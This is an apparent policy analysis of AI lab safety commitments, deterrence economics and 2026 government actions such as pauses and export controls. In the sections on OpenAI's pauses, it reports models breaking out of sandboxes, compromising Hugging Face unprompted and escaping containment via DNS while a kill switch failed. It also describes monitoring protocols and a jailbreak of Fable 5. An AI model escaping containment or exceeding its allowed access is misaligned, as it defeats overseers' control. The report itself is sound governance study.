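| A year's exclusion from the market, if the lab loses $40 billion in revenue and saves $20 billion in costs | $20 billion | More than 2% |

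With the fixed fine, a lab that is sure it will be caught still comes out $399 million ahead. Exclusion looks like by far the best deterrent, but only if the lab believes that officials would use it, and a government that relies on the lab's models might hesitate. If the government would exclude the lab in only one out of ten detected cases, the lab's expected loss is the same as from the 5% fine, and the authorities again have to detect more than 20% of violations to deter them.

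Lawsuits add to the expected penalty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the big AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause. But they would probably escape liability for some harms from many AI systems interacting, because victims could not prove which system was responsible.

### The same two labs under four arrangements

Under a voluntary pledge, the main penalty for a lab that skips its tests is that its rival stops testing too. Suppose breaking the pledge gains a lab $400 million once, but with both labs no longer testing, accidents cost each of them an average of $50 million with every later release. Ignoring interest, this penalty deters only a lab that expects more than eight further releases, and only if the rival can tell that the lab skipped its tests.

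An industry body can also threaten to expel members that break its rules. If membership brings a lab $100 million of extra business, the threat of losing it won't deter a lab that could gain $400 million by breaking the rules. If large customers refused to buy from non-members, so that expulsion cost the lab $4 billion, any chance of detection above 10% would be enough to deter it. The body's power would then come mainly from its members' customers.

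An agency that can block release depends much less on detection, because a lab cannot sell a model in secret. Both labs wait out the month, and neither loses business to the other. But the labs can still use their models internally while they wait. If a month of internal use speeds up the next model enough to earn a lab $400 million, the temptation is as large as before, and outsiders are much less likely to notice it.

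An international agreement could deter labs in different countries from skipping tests. If inspectors detect 30% of skipped tests and a violation costs the offender $2 billion in lost trade, the expected penalty is $600 million and the agreement holds. At a 15% detection rate, the expected penalty would be $300 million and the agreement would fail. Inspection can be imperfect, but it has to improve as the stakes rise. If secretly finishing a much stronger model were worth $10 billion, a 30% chance of detection would require a penalty of more than $33 billion.

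Inspection can also reduce the gain from cheating. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the most stable agreement is the one under which being the first to cheat adds least to a party's chance of winning the race. Continuous verification would probably keep that advantage small, because it makes a large secret lead hard to build.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why a pause may become harder to enforce over time. In Gan's example, two countries stop developing more capable models but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six. Because the other country has less and less time to respond, monitoring has to keep improving, and after about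 19 months it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

### A third lab that joins nothing

If a third lab stays outside every arrangement and skips its tests, it releases first and takes $200 million of business from each of the two careful labs. If one of those two also skips its tests, it wins $200 million from the remaining careful lab instead of losing $200 million to the third. The gain from skipping is still $400 million, so a penalty that deterred the two labs when there was no third lab will still deter them.

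Each careful lab now loses $200 million with every release, so it has a good reason to leave any arrangement it is free to leave. A pledge would probably collapse. An industry body would keep its members only if membership were worth more than the $400 million per release that a lab could gain by leaving and skipping its tests. The body also could not expel a lab that had never joined.

A national agency can also make the third lab wait if that lab sells in the agency's market. This solves the problem for a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, but not for a foreign lab that publishes its weights. Axios reports that American labs and officials already fear that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. The members of an international agreement could refuse to trade with the third lab's country, but this would work only if that country needed their chips or customers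 more than it valued its lead.

### Why firms join clubs that do not punish

By this calculation, an industry body without penalties should achieve little, yet companies often join such bodies. King and Lenox give two reasons in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their 2000 study of the American chemical industry.

Companies in an industry share a reputation. After the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The largest companies had so much to gain from a better image that joining an industry code made sense for them even if others contributed nothing. Jennifer Nash similarly finds that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries that the public and government distrust.

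The other reason is that a careless company can use membership to hide. Outsiders cannot tell it apart from careful members, and after an accident it can say that it followed accepted practice. A club that cannot exclude such companies may attract the ones with the most to hide. King and Lenox found some support for this, since dirtier firms were more likely to join and members improved no faster than non-members.

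Some scholars think clubs can work without formal penalties, because executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, adopt new norms and learn better methods from each other. That is plausible for safety measures that cost little, but embarrassment is less likely to outweigh $400 million. The Hugging Face break-in damaged the reputations of all the frontier labs, so they had reason to plan a body like SAFA whether or not they wanted strict rules.

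### Why a threat of law makes private rules stricter

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies a private body that polices fraud by its own members, as stock exchanges did. Because the body serves its members, it investigates less often than their customers would like. If the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, the body investigates more, but only just enough to keep the government out. The results of an experimental test, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, matched these predictions.

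In the example of the two labs, a $2 billion fine deters only if investigators detect more than 20% of skipped tests. A body run for the labs' benefit might detect only 5%. If the government would take over whenever the rate fell below 15%, the body would raise it only to 15%, and the labs would still profit from skipping tests. The threat of a takeover therefore has to be credible, and the minimum detection rate has to be high enough to deter skipping.

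This theory suggests that SAFA's rules will be about as strict as its founders think necessary to keep Congress from acting. The White House draft order posed a similar threat until it stalled, and the three bills now before Congress could pose one too if the labs came to believe that one of them might pass.

A private body's investigations can also displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere, as DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) show in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*. Similarly, customers might ask fewer questions of a lab with a SAFA certificate.

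### Where a rule applies

Weak safety rules can do harm if they apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a lab that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medical use. The two agree how to share the revenue, then each decides how much to invest in safety and performance. If the law sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist, the lab can spend less on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. In one numerical example with three specialists, such a rule made two of the products less safe than they would have been with no rule.

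Setting suitable minimums for both companies avoids this and can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. The result supports placing duties on frontier labs, as the main proposals of 2026 do, and not only on the businesses that use their models.

Customers can also push labs towards safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use a model bear some of the costs when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally raises the provider's spending on safety. Audits and fines raise that spending further but reduce the profits from adopting AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. However, customers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

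### What the assumptions decide

All these conclusions depend on payoffs that someone chose. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates 80 firms under five kinds of regulation, and its designers set the cost of each action and the harm it does. Such a simulation can show how a rule might fail, but not how often real companies would evade it.

Some studies replace the equations with language models, but these may be poor stand-ins for the executives of a frontier lab. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play developers, regulators and users. They were less trusting and less cooperative than standard game theory predicts, though the results may depend on the model used. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players choose between safe development, which advances them 1 step a round, and unsafe development, which advances them 1.5 steps but may make them lose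 everything at the end. Language models played more extreme strategies than people did.

Gan's figures also depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule still helps, but a government weighing the smaller reduction against, say, slower medical research might reasonably decide differently.

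Even the basic form of the game is in dispute. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that the form depends on the probabilities and payoffs assumed. In the example of the two labs, a lab that expected to lose $600 million to accidents if it skipped its tests would finish them without any law. But a lab that valued being first at $10 billion would skip them even if it were certain to pay the $2 billion fine.

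## How well AI companies have kept their own promises

Game theory predicts that a lab will break a promise if it gains a lot from doing so and rivals cannot see it. Frontier labs have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, long enough to check whether they keep them. Researchers have used what the companies publish to score how well they kept some of these promises, and the labs have rewritten others. In 2026, two labs also chose to hold back a model or stop training.

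### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Among other things, they promised to test their own models for dangers by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their models' weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

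Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

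The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. This gap does not show that joining an industry group makes a company keep its promises, because all six members had signed in the first round and, as large developers, probably have more people to write safety documents.

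Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of the companies make no models that produce either, so most of that half passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models.

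A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. A score of 1 is also weak evidence about conduct, because the researchers gave credit for useful steps even when a company also did things that worked against them. Meta's partnership with Thorn, a child-safety group, earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

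The scores also can't show what the promises changed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway, because it helps sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

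### The Seoul promise not to develop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies went further than the White House commitments, which did not require anyone to stop developing or deploying a model. Each company agreed to decide which risks were intolerable and publish a framework for managing them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. This promise covers training as well as release, so as written it is stronger than most of the plans that the labs' leaders published in 2026.

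Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is the clearest broken promise in the record, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

It is much harder to tell whether the other 12 companies have kept the promise to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that defines its own threshold loosely may never have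 to admit that a model has crossed it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades the companies twice a year. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June, including five companies' answers to a survey. These are the overall grades and three of the six areas:

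| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

The three leading labs did much better on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. So a company can be fairly open about its work without having a convincing plan for the worst risks.

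The grades depend heavily on judgement. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. This slightly disadvantages companies that disagree with the institute.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. This is one of its main findings, and it depends less on the graders' opinions because readers can check it by comparing versions of the companies' frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding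 before governments had a lasting alternative.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy's "if-then" commitments, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. ASL-3, for example, mainly covers models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

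The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then, of which these matter most here:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
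| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Makes promises to delay depend on what competitors do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may still pause in other situations |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Specifies that the automated-research threshold requires overall AI progress to speed up |

Some of these changes came shortly before the old rule would have mattered. Anthropic relaxed the rule on insiders in the same month that it first applied ASL-3. It argued that a biological model was more likely to be misused by large numbers of users getting round the safeguards than by an employee stealing the weights. That is plausible, but a standard does not tightly bind a company that can change it just before having to meet it.

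Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or would come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
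- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is when cutting corners is most tempting. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision entirely to the company.

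Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often did not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low. But the slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished only after stronger models had appeared. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

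The first and third reasons are strong arguments against a precise promise that nobody can keep, but weaker arguments against a promise to stop, since a lab that cannot build the necessary safeguards can still decline to train the model. The case against stopping is about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that no rival had yet put it in that position, so it gave up the promise before the promise had been tested.

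*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, says earlier versions of Anthropic's policy warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers who took the original promise as unconditional had overlooked that warning.

The older policy still had some effect. Anthropic says the need to meet ASL-3 drove it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and it applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it could not rule out the danger. It also credits the policy with encouraging similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laws such as California's SB 53 that require developers to publish theirs. Anthropic kept the promises it could meet at what it calls reasonable cost, including the ASL-3 safeguards, but withdrew the one that might have forced it to fall behind.

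### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, and to release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. Models with "High" capability now needed adequate safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for the "Critical" level.

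The 2025 version also added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions are useful, particularly the public announcement, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. OpenAI's leadership can also override its internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants it to give up.

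OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for meeting the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used inside the company that might get around human oversight. The promise to halt development is therefore mainly voluntary.

Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2024 framework that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps to control the risk. In February 2025 it added that it might not adopt the framework's measures unless other companies did too. Later updates covered more dangers, including manipulation and models that resist human control. But the Future of Life Institute still finds it unclear who at the company could halt a release without senior executives' agreement, and asks Google DeepMind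 to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses.

All three labs' frameworks therefore allow weaker protections if a rival is careless. If each lab acts on its clause, the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Conditional promises could also help every lab slow down, but none of these frameworks gives rivals a way to check on one another.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

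In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations but did not release it to the general public. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for them without human guidance. A single run could cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. A general release would have given criminals the same ability before software makers had time to fix the flaws.

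Anthropic kept developing the model and using it internally. In June it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, but the US government had it suspended within days. Because of the restriction, Anthropic went about two months without general sales of its strongest model, though it probably lost less than that suggests because it still had other models to sell.

Organisations with access to Mythos could test whether it was as good at hacking as Anthropic said, but they could not see how Anthropic's own staff were using it. No written promise clearly required Anthropic to limit access. Its policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking. The decision, Anthropic's best-known act of restraint, owed more to its leaders' judgement than to its framework, and different leaders, or the same ones under more pressure,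 could have decided otherwise.

### OpenAI's pause in August

The first of OpenAI's two pauses in training followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In internal tests, OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards to see how well they could hack. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

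OpenAI immediately stopped research-cluster workloads in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It then restored them one by one under tighter controls. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company trained and tested smaller ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

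OpenAI's actions partly fit its written promise. The 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level, and OpenAI did stop some of its most important training. But it had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, and some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter security. An outsider cannot say whether OpenAI fully kept the promise without knowing how strong the evidence was and exactly which work continued.

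OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The system examines a model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two steps can take an hour in total, about as long as one of OpenAI's models had already needed to break out of its sandbox.

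The pause was too short for OpenAI to lose its place at the frontier. By 11 September, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, a second pause that was unrelated to safety.

### The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October

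The August safeguards failed on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch for shutting down the model also failed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI says it can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This directly addresses the failure of the kill switch, but only OpenAI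 has tested the new one.

During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a lab should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind that nuclear plants use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before it was released to the public, though OpenAI's own staff can still decide that a weak case is good enough.

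| | Mythos Preview | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model's skill at hacking | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | A model's escape to the internet |
| What stopped | General release | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| How long | About two months, until Fable 5 | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 20 September to 1 October |
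| Who could check | Selected users could test the model | Hugging Face knew of the break-in; only OpenAI could confirm the pause | Only OpenAI |
| Known cost | Lost general sales | Research delays; about 20% extra computing for monitoring | Lost training time |

### Two resignations

Employees can see whether a lab follows its own rules, and some have said publicly that the labs are not careful enough. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he considered current models low-risk, but he largely conceded Coxon's point about future AI, personally putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

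David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). The two pauses support its claim that it sometimes slows down, but a second escape within weeks of the August reforms suggests that it had restarted before its controls were ready, which is closer to Robinson's view.

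Robinson's testimony deserves particular weight, because outsiders rely on the safety reports he helped to write. But two people who resigned are not a fair sample of thousands of employees, and those who think their company is careful have little reason to leave or speak publicly. Employees' silence is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's policy forbids contracts that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns, whereas the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A lack of public complaints from Meta staff would therefore be weak evidence that the company is safe.

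Public criticism may have had some effect. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious tone in September to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about escaped agents. At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival labs would join.

### The newest pledge

On 4 December 2026, companies and public figures published the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had gathered AI leaders in September. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The ten principles (Constantin, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026) include "prudence at the frontier" and a fair sharing of AI's benefits. Humans would keep responsibility for the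 most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

There is no record yet of whether companies have kept to the principles. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They may help people agree on values, but it will be hard to show that a company has breached them. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed them, saying that safety should set "the pace of progress". A scorer like Wang would need to know what pace that meant and what evidence would show that a company had exceeded it.

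### How far the record can be trusted

AI labs have sometimes slowed down alone, contrary to the simplest form of the collective-action argument. Anthropic gave up sales, and OpenAI twice stopped valuable training. But each stop was short, followed an obvious danger, and ended when the company chose, so these cases don't show whether a lab would let a rival overtake it for the sake of safety. The labs' written commitments are better evidence on that question. They suggest that labs would not, since the leading labs have all weakened the promises that would have required it.

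The stops may also have served the companies' own interests. A lab whose models break into other companies' systems faces lawsuits and angry customers, so even a purely selfish business would have reason to pause and repair its defences. The companies would have less reason to stop for a danger that stayed inside the company, such as research accelerating faster than anyone could check.

Outsiders also know only about the cases that became public. A lab that reached a threshold and carried on would have had good reason to keep quiet. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and said it was introducing a new process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company may have missed incidents before it had that process. Disclosure also makes an open lab look worse than a secretive one. OpenAI has published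 a longer list of incidents than its rivals, which could mean that it is more careless, looks harder for problems, or admits to more of them.

If Anthropic paused training now, METR's embedded evaluators could see what stopped and when it restarted. They could also notice if the company reached one of its own thresholds without pausing, which no study of published documents can detect.

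## What governments have actually stopped or required

Anthropic and OpenAI ended their own pauses when they chose to. In June 2026, however, the US government kept both companies' newest models from the public, Anthropic's by order and OpenAI's by request. President Trump ruled out licensing AI models that same month. The order and the request both worked quickly, but neither followed a published standard. By then, California and the European Union already had laws for frontier models, and New York and Illinois were preparing their own. These laws set standards, but most of them cannot be used to stop a model.

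### A voluntary scheme with a classified threshold

Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a testing scheme with AI developers. It has four steps:

1. Agencies measure models' hacking skills with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
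2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it can choose together with the government.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The scheme covers only hacking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI's own agreements with developers also cover biological and chemical risks.

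Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model. He may have lacked the power to require it. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called a voluntary scheme "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He said no existing national security law offered an obvious way to make a company hand over a model for testing.

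The White House had finalised its framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking powers by 4 August, weeks after rogue agents broke into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents anyway (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

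### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while only a few partners in defensive cybersecurity received Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

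At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Gizmodo reports that the company needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

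The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, and a company that knew its customers' nationalities could have kept selling to Americans. It also did not cover Anthropic's older models or the training of new ones. But the company's foreign employees needed a licence too, and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

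The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). In this case, a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would halt nearly all new releases.

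Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company later tested the claim on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government's actions are fairly consistent with the results, because it lifted the controls after Anthropic made a narrow fix.

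That fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. The models had been offline for 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

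### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get an export licence, in confidence and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

The legal basis was doubtful, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain how the models would help military intelligence.

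A model's answer to a foreign user may not be an export at all. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

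The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on release to foreigners exempt the version of ordinary software that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises the separate possibility that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed for a cyberattack. That theory would support limits on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

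The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress had already asked Commerce to explain what they called a "significant new application" of export controls.

Critics also objected to how the government reached its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but the government had published no standard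 that could have shown they had other grounds for the decision.

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks thought, a public consultation would have been too slow to help. But the government could have given Anthropic its evidence in writing, or let another agency check it, without losing more than a day or two.

The directive also cut off foreign governments and companies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had told US security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system their personnel relied on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", as Just Security reports.

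### The request to delay GPT-5.6
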